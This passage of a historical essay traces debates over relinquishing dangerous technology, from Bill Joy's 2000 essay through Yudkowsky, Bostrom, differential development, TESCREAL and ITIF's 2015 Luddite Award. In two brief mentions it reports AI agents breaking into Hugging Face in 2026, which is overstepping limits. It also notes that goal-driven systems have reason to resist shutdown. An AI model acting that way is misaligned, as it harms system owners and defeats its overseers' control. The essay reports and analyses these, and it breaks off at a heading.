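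His example of narrow relinquishment was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded. It asked researchers not to build machines that could copy themselves in a natural environment. He also liked a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle in which a machine has to fetch the instructions for copying itself from a secure central computer. His other safeguards were regulators, defences tailored to each technology and police surveillance.

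The argument that a ban would drive research underground is stronger for genetics than for advanced computer chips, because a few people can hide a genetics laboratory much more easily than a chip factory. The argument also counts against Kurzweil's own proposal, since a terrorist would ignore the Foresight guideline as readily as a ban on the whole field. The advantage of a narrow rule is that responsible researchers stay in the field and can work on defences.

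Biologists have since made a similar proposal. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, a goal some of them had been working towards. These bacteria would be made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. The scientists wanted to give up this one kind of self-replicating organism and keep the rest of synthetic biology.

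Oddly, Kurzweil conceded that Kaczynski was right about how deeply the benefits and risks of technology are entangled. He quoted "one observer" on how medicine depends on the whole technological system, then revealed that the observer was Kaczynski. But if the benefits and risks were completely entangled, fine-grained relinquishment would be impossible too.

Kurzweil's main evidence for optimism was the computer virus. People had feared that self-copying programs would destroy computer networks, but antivirus defences kept the damage to well under a tenth of one per cent of the benefits. Joy drew the opposite lesson. The day after the "I Love You" virus spread around the world in May 2000, he warned that someone might soon distribute a "self-propagating bomb" just as easily, the Harvard Crimson reported. Kurzweil answered the objection that computer viruses do not kill by saying that people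 would respond far more intensely to a deadly replicator. They did respond more intensely to Covid-19 than to any computer virus, and it still killed millions. A software company can send out a repair overnight, but a vaccine takes months at best to develop, make and distribute.

### Max More's objections

The philosopher Max More ran the Extropy Institute, which promoted transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to extend human life and abilities. In the institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he accused Joy of a "public show of ignorance" about years of work on these dangers, particularly at Foresight.

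The charge is partly fair, since Joy barely engaged with existing proposals for controlling nanotechnology or AI. But More was careless himself. He complained that Joy gave no credit to Foresight, although Joy wrote that Drexler had anticipated many of the problems and founded the institute to prepare for them. Joy also discussed Kurzweil's prediction that people would gradually merge with machines, and doubted that anything human would survive the process, yet More claimed that the essay never discussed it. He also got the hotel conversation wrong, replacing Searle with Moravec.

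Max More had better arguments about whether relinquishment could work. He wrote that six billion people would never agree to it, and that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. If only responsible people gave up a technology, they would be disarming themselves. He conceded that reckless developers would refuse even Kurzweil's narrow rules, so he wanted open societies to move faster and develop defences. This partly resembles what is now called differential technological development.

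More also thought relinquishment was immoral because people die every day of diseases that new technology might cure. He called ageing and death the "serial extinction of humanity". Delaying cures would be a serious harm, and Joy should have discussed it further. But this is mainly an argument against stopping medical research, most of which could continue under a ban on self-copying machines. More also said that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved humanity's chances of survival, because he valued the search for knowledge and progress above survival alone. Extinction would end that search, so even someone with More's values should accept some delay to prevent it.

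### Society's power to adapt

In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid argued that Joy had overlooked how people's responses affect technology. They recalled that in the 1950s enthusiasts had expected a small nuclear power plant in every home, while pessimists expected nuclear war. Both groups looked only at the technology. Protesters, regulators, treaties and the neighbours of damaged reactors then slowed nuclear power "to a crawl". Genetically modified food was meeting similar resistance in 2000. The agricultural company Monsanto had suspended research on sterile seeds, and shoppers were boycotting modified products.

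They also accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", or assuming that every later step will be easy once someone has taken the first. This was a fair criticism of Joy on nanotechnology, where he jumped from promising work on molecular circuits to machines that could destroy the biosphere.

But many of the forces Brown and Duguid describe consist of people demanding limits on a technology, much as Joy did. They partly acknowledge this when they compare him with Thomas Malthus and H. G. Wells, whose warnings, they say, helped prevent the predicted disasters. They offer no evidence that Malthus's warnings led anyone to grow more food. If warnings do have this effect, Joy's critics had reason to thank him, as Brown and Duguid did.

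Their nuclear example also depends on accidents that people survived. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned many voters against reactors, and governments then had time to change the rules. Joy worried about an accident that would leave nobody to learn from it.

### The record of biological weapons

Joy's evidence that people can give up a dangerous technology came mostly from biological weapons. The United States had abandoned them unilaterally, a decision that President Nixon announced in November 1969 and that Joy called "a shining example of relinquishment". According to Joy, the reasoning was that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are then easy to copy, so the country would be safer not developing them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 made the ban international.

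Joy did not mention that the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. Joy's footnote on the convention cites a lecture by Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist whose team had traced the outbreak to the military site.

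So a treaty without inspectors did not stop a determined government from hiding a very large programme for years. This is strong evidence for More's view that others will cheat, but it counts against his claim that one-sided relinquishment means disarmament. The United States gave up its biological weapons while the Soviet Union built more, yet the Soviets gained no obvious advantage, because the Americans still had nuclear weapons and their generals had never found much use for biological ones. No company was selling biological weapons either, whereas genetics, nanotechnology and robotics offered much larger rewards to whoever kept developing them.

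The ban was also narrow, outlawing weapons but not microbiology. Joy's best precedent therefore supports Kurzweil's version of relinquishment more than it supports abandoning whole fields of research.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which Joy mentions only in passing, supports his case better. Its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants, which shows that inspecting a profitable industry is possible. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, but Syria used chemical weapons again after joining in 2013.

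Joy admitted that arms control had worked less well for nuclear weapons than for biological ones. An American plan for international control failed at the United Nations after 1946, the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both countries had hydrogen bombs. Governments that expected superintelligence to give them a decisive advantage would probably compete to build it, as these two did with the hydrogen bomb, rather than agree to give it up.

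### An insider on the cover of *Wired*

Five years earlier, *Wired* had sent Kevin Kelly to bet against Kirkpatrick Sale. Now it gave its cover to Joy, who shared some of Sale's fears, and Brown and Duguid called the change "an important and surprising moment in the digital zeitgeist". Markoff (2000) observed in the New York Times that such warnings had usually come from social critics or scientists outside the mainstream. Joy had built computer technology himself, so critics could not dismiss him as someone who did not understand it or who wanted to stop others from using what he had no part in making.

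Joy's magazine article got him the kind of hearing that Kaczynski had claimed he had to kill people to get. According to *Sun Rises Over Aspen's Bill Joy*, Joy appeared on NPR, CNN, *Good Morning America*, Fox News and several other outlets between 13 and 17 March. Kurzweil admitted that the warnings were not entirely new and attributed the attention to Joy's credibility. He compared Joy to George Soros, the currency speculator who had made news by criticising capitalism.

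Joy helped his opponents by quoting Kaczynski. Within days, The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) reported that sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals, had pounced on the quotation. Joy complained to Reiss in 2003 that online readers could not easily tell his words from Kaczynski's.

Joy had less influence on his own industry. He told Chaudhry (2000), in *Valley to Bill Joy*, that Silicon Valley had shown no "broad outpouring of concern" and that ordinary people seemed to understand the point better. In the same article, Merkle called relinquishment impossible, and foolish if other countries might go ahead. Moravec said people would turn into robots, which he called "both inevitable and desirable". Technology shares had peaked only weeks earlier, in March. Jennifer Cobb, a theologian who had worked in the industry for 20 years, said Silicon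 Valley cared more about taking companies public quickly.

Joy kept publicizing his concerns for a while. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, counted at least one article or talk a week by October, but noted that Joy had few practical measures to offer. The omission was deliberate, Joy told Reiss: "If I had proposed a set of solutions, it wouldn't have been as striking." Soon after the essay, he had published a short list of suggestions in the Washington Post, but it got much less attention than he wanted. He also wrote two book manuscripts. He decided that people no longer needed the first, a wake-up call, and he held back the second because he was not satisfied with its prescriptions.

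By 2003 Joy wanted scientists to police themselves instead of having governments do it, a much weaker demand than the essay's call for verification on an unprecedented scale. In a later interview with the journalist Steven Levy, reproduced on the website Afflictor, he said of AI, "I don't know how to slow the thing down", and said he was working on clean technology instead. A much less famous campaigner with a specific demand and an organisation might have achieved more after the first month.

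The essay may have influenced American nanotechnology research. In *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later*, the economics writer James Pethokoukis suggests that fear of the dangers Joy described may have kept the American government's nanotechnology programme, which began in 2000, away from Drexler's self-copying machines. If so, he regrets it, because he thinks such machines could have made everyone richer. Another explanation is that prominent chemists, including the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley, argued publicly that Drexler's machines could not work, which would have been reason enough not to fund them.

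### Joy's forecasts in 2026

Joy gave dates for several of his predictions, so his record is easier to check than Kaczynski's.

| Forecast in 2000 | Due | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits made of single molecules mature and become "enormously lucrative" | About 2010 | Wrong. Chip makers still use silicon. |
| A breakthrough makes assemblers possible, machines that build almost anything molecule by molecule | "Quite likely" by 2020 | Wrong. Nobody has built one. |
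| Manufacturers can make computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, in quantity | 2030 | Roughly right for the best AI chips, though not for personal computers. |
| Computing power makes an intelligent robot possible, and a robot species soon follows | 2030 | Partly right about intelligence, wrong so far about robots that reproduce. |

Joy was too confident about nanotechnology. Pethokoukis notes that the products on sale are things like waterproof fabrics, scratch-resistant coatings and engine lubricants. In 2004 Drexler himself, writing with Chris Phoenix, argued that molecular manufacturing would not need machines that copy themselves in the open, which removed much of the reason for anyone to risk gray goo. Joy later shifted his own concern, telling Levy that "the really dangerous nanotech is genetic".

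His forecast about computing power has proved more accurate. A desktop computer of 2000 could do about a billion arithmetic operations a second, and a leading AI chip can now do more than a million billion, at lower precision. Engineers achieved this with silicon and huge numbers of parallel calculations, rather than the molecular circuits Joy was counting on.

Brown and Duguid were right that dangerous nanomachines were far off, but they were badly wrong about AI. They wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from building a machine with a five-year-old's language, learning or common sense. They also said that artificial life would remain a metaphor rather than a threat until it could do things like enter a debate or take a class. Chatbots can now debate and handle language far better than a small child can, though robots still struggle with many physical tasks that a child finds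 easy.

Joy underestimated the danger of AI that has no body. He thought that self-copying software was at worst a nuisance that could take down a network, and that only robots, germs and nanomachines could do serious physical harm. But a program can also do such harm if it controls money, laboratory equipment or other people's computers, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were software. More had noted in 2000 that runaway AI was getting less attention than nanotechnology, and that his fellow transhumanists were already writing about "unfriendly AI", work that Joy did not mention.

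## The technology enthusiasts who founded AI safety

In the late 1990s two young transhumanists, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, argued about superintelligence on the Extropians mailing list, which More's institute ran. Both hoped people would build it. Yudkowsky later co-founded the organisation now called MIRI, and Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave "existential risk" its standard definition. They shared the neo-Luddites' fear that a technology might destroy humanity but agreed with them on little else.

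### A plan to build superintelligence by 2010

Yudkowsky was 17 in November 1996 when he announced a web page called "Staring Into The Singularity". He said in *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996) that the page included the interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of an intelligence greater than any human's.

He described his upbringing in a 2008 essay, *Raised in Technophilia*. His father used to say that modern regulators would have outlawed the car to protect the saddle industry. At nine he read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a reply to people who predicted that the Earth would soon run out of resources. He came to see history as a long fight between the engineers who raised living standards and the people who opposed vaccination, anaesthetics and steam engines.

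His first doubts, in 1997 or 1998, were about nanotechnology. Other enthusiasts said that hostile nanomachines would be easy to defend against, and he pointed out that nobody could even secure a computer network. He realised that intelligent life might not survive, but he concluded that people should develop AI even faster, so that it would arrive before nanotechnology.

This made sense only if superintelligence was safe, and he thought it was. According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, another of his later essays, he believed that any superintelligence would automatically do what was right and understand morality better than people do. Bostrom disagreed in December 1998, in an exchange that survives in an email by Yudkowsky (1998). Bostrom wrote that some very intelligent people are very wicked, and that he saw no reason why wickedness should become impossible above a certain level of intelligence.

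In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed that programmers write a "seed AI", less intelligent than a human, which would redesign itself repeatedly until it was far more intelligent. He wanted this finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005, to beat nanotechnological war. He argued that supporters should resist any regulation of AI and evade it if they lost, if necessary by moving the project to Australia or China. The safest path, he wrote, required "no interference from politicians" and "citadels of technophobia worrying about something else". He raised the ethical problem of leaving out "the average guy", but called it somewhat moot because everyone would find out eventually. The plan is a very clear example of what Glendinning objected to, people planning to transform society without consulting it.

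Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel on 27 July 2000. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the institute's official mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". When the institute began taking tax-deductible donations in 2001, it said its long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity", in an announcement that appears in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*.

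### What changed Yudkowsky's mind

"Friendly" meant benevolent, so Yudkowsky was already thinking about safety when the institute began. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described the design features a benevolent mind would need. But he still believed only in theory that the project could fail. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he describes how that changed in late 2002.

No accident or experiment prompted the change. Yudkowsky had reached a better understanding of optimisation, the process by which a system searches for outcomes that score well by some measure. He looked back at his AI proposals of 1997, asked what they would really have done, and decided that they would have killed him along with everyone else. His reasoning went roughly like this:

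1. Very few of the possible designs for a powerful AI would produce a future that people want.
2. Someone who does not understand how such a mind works has no good reason to expect to hit so small a target. "You can't prove it will fail" is the reasoning of a person who buys a lottery ticket.
3. Being more careful than the competition is not enough. Nature does not grade on a curve, and the best project available can still kill everyone.
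4. The builder should therefore stop until there is positive evidence that the design is safe.

The first step is open to dispute. Today's chatbots learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so any goals they end up with are not a random draw from all possible goals. Researchers still argue about whether that brings them close enough to the target. The essay is also a memoir, written six years after the event, although the documents from 1996 to 2000 confirm its account of his earlier views.

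He did not become suspicious of technology in general. In *Raised in Technophilia* he still complained that American drug regulators were too slow, citing an estimate that their delays prevented 5,000 deaths a year and caused at least 20,000 to 120,000. So he was applying a rule to AI that he would have considered disastrous for medicines. The two positions are consistent if what matters is whether people can correct a mistake. Doctors can stop prescribing a drug that kills people, but if a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to shut it down.

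Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, commented on the 2008 essay that making AI safe would probably take longer than building the first powerful system, so a project that solved safety before building was unlikely to finish first. Another commenter replied that there was no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. If both were right, the careful project could succeed only if somebody stopped the others. Yudkowsky first publicly called for a worldwide halt in 2023, in *Time*.

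The institute changed more slowly than its founder. In 2007 its official mission was still to develop "safe, stable" artificial general intelligence, and it did not add the aim of helping humanity survive future technologies until 2010. By June of that year *Singularity Summit* (2010), a blog post by the charity evaluator GiveWell, described the mission as lowering the risks of AI. Ben Goertzel, the institute's former director of research, did not change with it. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* he accepted that advanced AI might threaten humanity's existence, but complained that he had never seen a clear logical argument for the institute's much stronger claim. The institute took its present name in 2013.

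### Bostrom's definition of an existential risk

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defined an existential risk as one that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The first half of the definition covers sudden extinctions, which Bostrom called bangs. One of his examples is a superintelligence that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculating device.

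The second half of Bostrom's definition shows how far he was from the technology critics. It covers "crunches", in which people live on but never develop into "posthumanity", for example because technological progress stops. If Glendinning's villages, with their organic farms and solar heaters, lasted for ever, Bostrom would class them with extinction as an existential disaster. He also wrote that without technology humanity's chances of avoiding existential risks would be "nil". That follows from his definition, which already counts the failure to develop technology as a disaster, so people who don't share his ambition for the species need not accept the claim.

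Although Bostrom was enthusiastic about technology, he called for more drastic measures than Joy, whom he thanked for discussions. He wrote that if a country refused to join a regime controlling advanced nanotechnology, other states would have to use force as a last resort. He thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, though he called this a subjective opinion.

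### Slowing some technologies and speeding up others

Joy had asked scientists to give up dangerous research, and Bostrom thought this would usually fail. He argued that a technology with large commercial value is probably impossible to ban completely, and that a single breach could be fatal if the technology copies itself. But people can influence the order in which technologies arrive, so he proposed what he called "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones.

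Vaccines and engineered diseases are one example. Scientists can alter a virus so that it spreads more easily or kills more often, and in 2011 two laboratories modified H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. A vaccine platform is a standard method, such as messenger RNA, in which the manufacturer changes little more than the genetic sequence for each new disease. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's sequence in January 2020, but testing and manufacturing took most of the year. Vaccine researchers now hope to cut the whole process to 100 days.

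Suppose, with invented dates, that small groups can make an enhanced flu by 2035, but 100-day vaccines won't be ready until 2040. For five years, an attacker could start a pandemic and vaccines would come too late. Governments might delay the enhanced flu to 2038 by refusing to fund enhancement research and requiring companies that sell DNA to check their orders. They might also get the vaccines ready by 2037 by paying for trials and spare factories. The vaccines would then arrive a year before the threat, and biologists would have given up very little. Even if each policy gained only one year, the dangerous period would shrink from five years to three.

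### Who can tell protection from danger

One of Bostrom's examples shows how hard it can be to keep the two kinds of research apart. Australian scientists trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. They published the method. Scientists who enhance viruses on purpose often say their work helps vaccine makers prepare, so they would call it protective.

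*Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) collects cases on which well-informed people disagree. A shield against nuclear missiles protects a country but also lets it attack without fearing retaliation. Brain implants might help people keep up with AI or help governments control them. Some climate scientists see artificially cooling the planet as protective, while Bostrom warned in 2019 against forms that would let individuals alter the climate on their own. Even a vaccine could help an attacker who immunised one population before infecting another, though Nielsen, a physicist, thinks vaccines are protective overall.

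He considers fire-resistant building materials a clear case of protection, but asbestos was one of them and has killed a great many people.

Superintelligence is the most awkward case for differential development. In 2002 Bostrom listed it among the technologies "especially worth promoting", because it could give advice on policy and speed up defences against nanomachines. He knew it was dangerous too, but thought people would have to face those dangers eventually. Yudkowsky had reasoned similarly in 1998. Nielsen objects that a superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders, and wonders whether people treat as dangerous whatever the public is worrying about at the time, which in 2002 was nanotechnology. Differential development therefore did not keep Bostrom, who invented the idea, from making the mistake that safety advocates now fear most. Applying it requires first sorting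 technologies into protective and dangerous ones, which is much of the difficulty.

Nielsen recommends that independent evaluators from different backgrounds do the sorting and repeat it regularly. This seems right, because a laboratory or company will usually believe that its own product is protective. The principle is most reliable for things that do one job and are hard to use against anyone, such as air filters and masks, and least reliable for general-purpose technologies, of which AI is the most general.

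He also notes that the principle assumes the cure for technology is more technology, which gives more power to the people who make it. A critic like Winner would ask who owns the vaccine factory. Nielsen thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly. A ban can be useful even if some people evade it, just as locks are useful even though they don't stop every burglar, and like Brown and Duguid, he points to the opposition that slowed nuclear power. Bostrom had also made an exception for technologies that need rare materials or large factories. That exception covers the most capable AI systems, since only a few factories can make the chips and one Dutch company, ASML, dominates the market for the machines that print them.

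### Andreessen against Buterin

In October 2023 Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on the website of his investment firm. He credited technology and markets with nearly all human progress and listed existential risk among the ideas he considered enemies, along with sustainability, technology ethics, the precautionary principle and "de-growth". He thus grouped Bostrom, who counts the end of technological growth as a catastrophe, with people who want less growth.

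Andreessen wrote that slowing AI would cost lives and that deaths AI could have prevented were "a form of murder". Max More had used much the same argument against Bill Joy. Those deaths would be real if AI can produce the cures, but a fair count must also include the people an AI disaster might kill. Andreessen left them out because he did not believe in the disaster. In an essay that June, he had argued that AI is mathematics and code, with no evolved drive to survive, and so has no motive to kill anyone. But the loss-of-control argument does not depend on such a drive, because almost any goal gives a system reason to stay switched on.

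Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied in November with an essay, "My techno-optimism". He agreed that most technology had been very good for people and that delaying it does harm. But he thought AI was different, because it could replace humans as the most intelligent species on Earth. He also rejected Andreessen's view that markets would steer technology well enough if governments left them alone. He proposed "d/acc", in which the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. The plan was to speed up work on clean indoor air, vaccines, secure software and better ways to check information.

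Buterin's version of differential development relies less on central authority than Bostrom's. Bostrom included surveillance among the technologies worth promoting, but Buterin prefers defences that people can use without a strong central authority watching them. This is close to Mumford's preference for tools that people direct for themselves. Buterin is still a transhumanist in one respect, since he hopes brain implants will let humans keep up with machines. That hope conflicts with the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, which rejects altering humanity.

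By 2026 Andreessen's position had money and political influence behind it. In August 2025 his firm helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose candidates in the 2026 elections who favour strict AI rules. The group that Gage calls the Tech Right holds views much like Andreessen's. Buterin, meanwhile, has moved closer to the safety advocates. In January 2025 he suggested that governments prepare a "soft pause", a way to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would stop working unless international bodies renewed their permission every week. No government has adopted the idea, and it would need the kind of central authority he distrusts. In 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which made it harder to assume that software defences will keep up on their own.

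### The TESCREAL critique

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, think disputes like this one hide how much the two sides share. In a 2024 paper they grouped seven ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is the hope of spreading intelligence through the universe. Rationalism here means the movement that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on clear thinking, and longtermism is the view that protecting the very long-term future is a key moral priority.

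*Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026, written with Serena Oduro) summarises and adopts Gebru and Torres's case. Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to early twentieth-century eugenicists, who wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They argue that its members inherited the eugenicists' ideas about intelligence and IQ and imagine a superintelligence as the final improvement. They also argue that the members promise a paradise and warn of an apocalypse, and that the warning makes the members want to build the technology first. In their account, harm to a particular group, such as Black people, never seems important to the members because it does not threaten the whole species.

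Evidence supports parts of this. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society a few years later. Bostrom's 2002 paper discusses "dysgenic" pressures, meaning the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children, although he did not think them urgent. He also sent a racist email about intelligence to the Extropians list in the 1990s, for which he apologised in 2023. Yudkowsky's 1999 plan fits the claim about apocalypse very well, since he was hurrying to build AI because he feared nanotechnology.

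Ozy Brennan defended the movements in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024), objecting that the acronym lumps together groups that disagree about most things. In 2023, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, transhumanists on the political left, compared the critique to a conspiracy theory and pointed out that socialists and feminists have also hoped to transform humanity through technology. Transhumanists add that they want individuals to choose for themselves, whereas eugenicists sterilised people by force. This difference is important, though parents may feel pressed to enhance their children if everyone else does.

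The history also has no bearing on whether the loss-of-control argument about AI is sound. None of the argument's steps requires anyone to care about IQ or posthumanity, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came to fear superintelligence after decades of ordinary research on neural networks. The critique is better at explaining the founders' choice of priorities and why so few of them considered not building superintelligence.

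Silva tested the claim about priorities by having language models classify 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. Of the 2,182 papers classified as AI safety, only eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. This result is partly due to the method. Each paper could belong to only one category, and the definitions assigned discrimination to ethics and catastrophic risk to safety, so a paper mainly about racial bias could not count as a safety paper. Silva also gave the models only titles and abstracts.

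The two groups of researchers seldom write papers together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship and found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one group. However, about half of the researchers they mapped had used the vocabulary of both fields, so the groups are less separate than that figure suggests.

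### Friends and investors in the AI companies

Safety advocates also face the charge that they belong to the industry they criticise. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, makes this charge by comparing them to one of three groups of environmentalists. The first group wants society to use much less energy, and the second wants plenty of solar, wind or nuclear energy. The third, which resembles safety advocates, accepts fossil fuels and works on cleaner coal and pipelines that leak less. Its members might well go to the same parties as oil executives, and nobody would be surprised if one of them founded a fracking company.

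AI Impacts compares AI safety researchers to the pipeline engineers. Both the researchers and the AI companies expect AI to create a technological utopia, and their main disagreement is over how hard it will be to make AI safe. This is why safety researchers so often join or start AI companies.

MIRI's early history supports this. The investor Peter Thiel began funding the institute in 2006 and met DeepMind's founders through its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, before investing in their company. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, matched donations to the institute in the winter of 2010 and later invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic. Timelines records that Tallinn discussed the institute's work with Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell in 2011, and that Dario Amodei joined their first call. Amodei now runs Anthropic, and Karnofsky works there. Yudkowsky wanted to prevent a race to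 build advanced AI, but Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in the technology and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

Such ties give advocates knowledge and access that outsiders lack. They also give some advocates a financial interest in the companies' success, which readers of their policy proposals ought to know about. But MIRI now wants governments to stop the companies from doing what they were founded to do, so the ties do not make the advocates a front for the industry. MIRI has lost friends over this position. According to the Washington Post, Thiel told an audience in 2025 that the modern Antichrist would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, and gave Yudkowsky as an example.

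The comparison with fossil fuels fits MIRI less well than it once did, because MIRI now wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, which is more like shutting the oil wells than engineering a pipeline. MIRI's leaders have not given up on the technology, though. A 2022 essay by two of them, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, argues that superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future but far from sufficient. AI Impacts would like more people to work directly on cures, abundant energy and space travel, without assuming that anyone has to build a superintelligence first.

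## The Luddite Award for Musk, Hawking and other AI "alarmists", 2015

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the loss-of-control argument to readers who had never heard of the Extropians, including Elon Musk. Over the next few months, Musk, physicist Stephen Hawking and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates publicly said that advanced AI might threaten humanity. In January 2016, a Washington think tank gave its 2015 Luddite Award to "alarmists" like them, although its president did not believe that Musk or Hawking was a Luddite.

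### The warnings and the headlines

Musk gave his warning on 24 October 2014, at an aeronautics conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. An audience member asked whether he planned to enter AI and whether it was nearly ready. According to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*, he replied that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". He said he was increasingly inclined to think there should be "some regulatory oversight", perhaps international, to stop people doing "something very foolish". He compared AI developers to the man in stories who draws a pentagram and is sure he can control the demon.

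TechNewsWorld's *Elon Musk Calls for Preventive AI Demon Wrangling* noted that Musk took questions for more than an hour, mostly about subjects such as electric cars and Mars, and spent only seconds on AI. The news coverage focused on those seconds, and paid more attention to his demon comparison than to his suggestion of regulatory oversight. International Business Times' *Forget Islamist Militants Or Ebola* ranked AI above two dangers he didn't mention in his answer. Digital Trends' *Elon Musk warns MIT students against 'summoning the demon' of AI* reported that he wanted oversight to prevent machines from enslaving humanity, which he hadn't said either.

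In an interview that December, the BBC asked Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed and spoke through a computer, about new software that helped him communicate. He answered that "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race", as City AM's *Stephen Hawking* reports. According to RNZ's *AI could be a 'threat to mankind'* (2014), he reasoned that such an AI would redesign itself faster and faster, and that humans evolve too slowly to compete. He did not propose a policy. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking* has the end of the human race in its headline, but the article adds that he saw many benefits in new technology as well as some risks.

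During a question-and-answer session on Reddit in January 2015, a user asked Gates how much of a threat superintelligence would be. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* reproduces his reply. He expected machines to do many jobs at first without being superintelligent, which "should be positive if we manage it well". He thought they would be intelligent enough to be a concern a few decades later, and he did not understand why some people were not concerned. The New Daily's *Gates warns of robot rise* (2015) made this sound much more urgent. Design News (2015) reported that in the same session Gates looked forward to robots that could pick fruit and move hospital patients.

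The most carefully worded warning was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, published on 11 January 2015. It called for more research on making AI systems "do what we want them to do" and said that AI might help end disease and poverty. It did not call for a pause or a ban, and it never mentions extinction, although an attached paper on research topics discusses losing control of AI.

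The letter was mild enough that Yann LeCun, the founders of DeepMind and the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia signed it. Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft, also signed, and he "fundamentally" did not believe AI posed any great risk, according to The Week's *Bill Gates*. Yet Gizmodo described the letter as a warning that AI might escape human control and become "an apocalyptic threat".

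### Ten nominees and a public vote

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which promotes policies to speed up innovation, started its Luddite Awards the year before it nominated Musk. It defined a Luddite as "someone who seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies", according to Raw Story's *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'* (2015). The first award went to Arizona, Michigan, New Jersey and Texas for stopping Musk's own company, Tesla, from selling cars directly to customers, according to The Kurzweil Library's *AI ‘alarmists’ nominated for 2015 ‘Luddite Award’* (2015).

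On 21 December 2015 ITIF (2015) announced ten nominees and invited the public to vote online:

- "alarmists", including Musk and Hawking, who predicted an AI apocalypse;
- campaigners for a ban on "killer robots", weapons that choose their own targets;
- Vermont and other states that limited automatic licence plate readers;
- governments in Europe, China and elsewhere that protected taxi drivers from car-sharing services;
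- the American paper industry, for opposing electronic labels;
- California's governor, for vetoing radio tags in driving licences;
- Wyoming, for in effect outlawing "citizen science", the collection of scientific data by amateurs;
- the Federal Communications Commission, for its broadband rules;
- the Center for Food Safety, for fighting genetically modified food;
- Ohio and other states that banned red-light cameras.

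The ten nominees had little in common, and someone could share any one of their objections while rejecting the other nine. A legislator who restricts licence plate readers is usually worried about what the police will do with the records, and the paper industry wanted to protect its sales. Musk was worried about a single technology, AI, because he thought its makers might fail to control it.

Technology critics had already attacked the awards. An essay in boundary 2 online about the 2014 list accused ITIF of "dubious historical scholarship" and "a profound anti-democratic tendency". The complaint about democracy also applies to the 2015 list, since elected politicians had made several of the decisions it listed.

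The alarmists won with 27 per cent of the vote. That was well above the 10 per cent each nominee would have received in an even split, but nearly three-quarters of voters chose someone else. The poll was also open and online, so it reflects only the views of people who decided to take part.

### ITIF's argument

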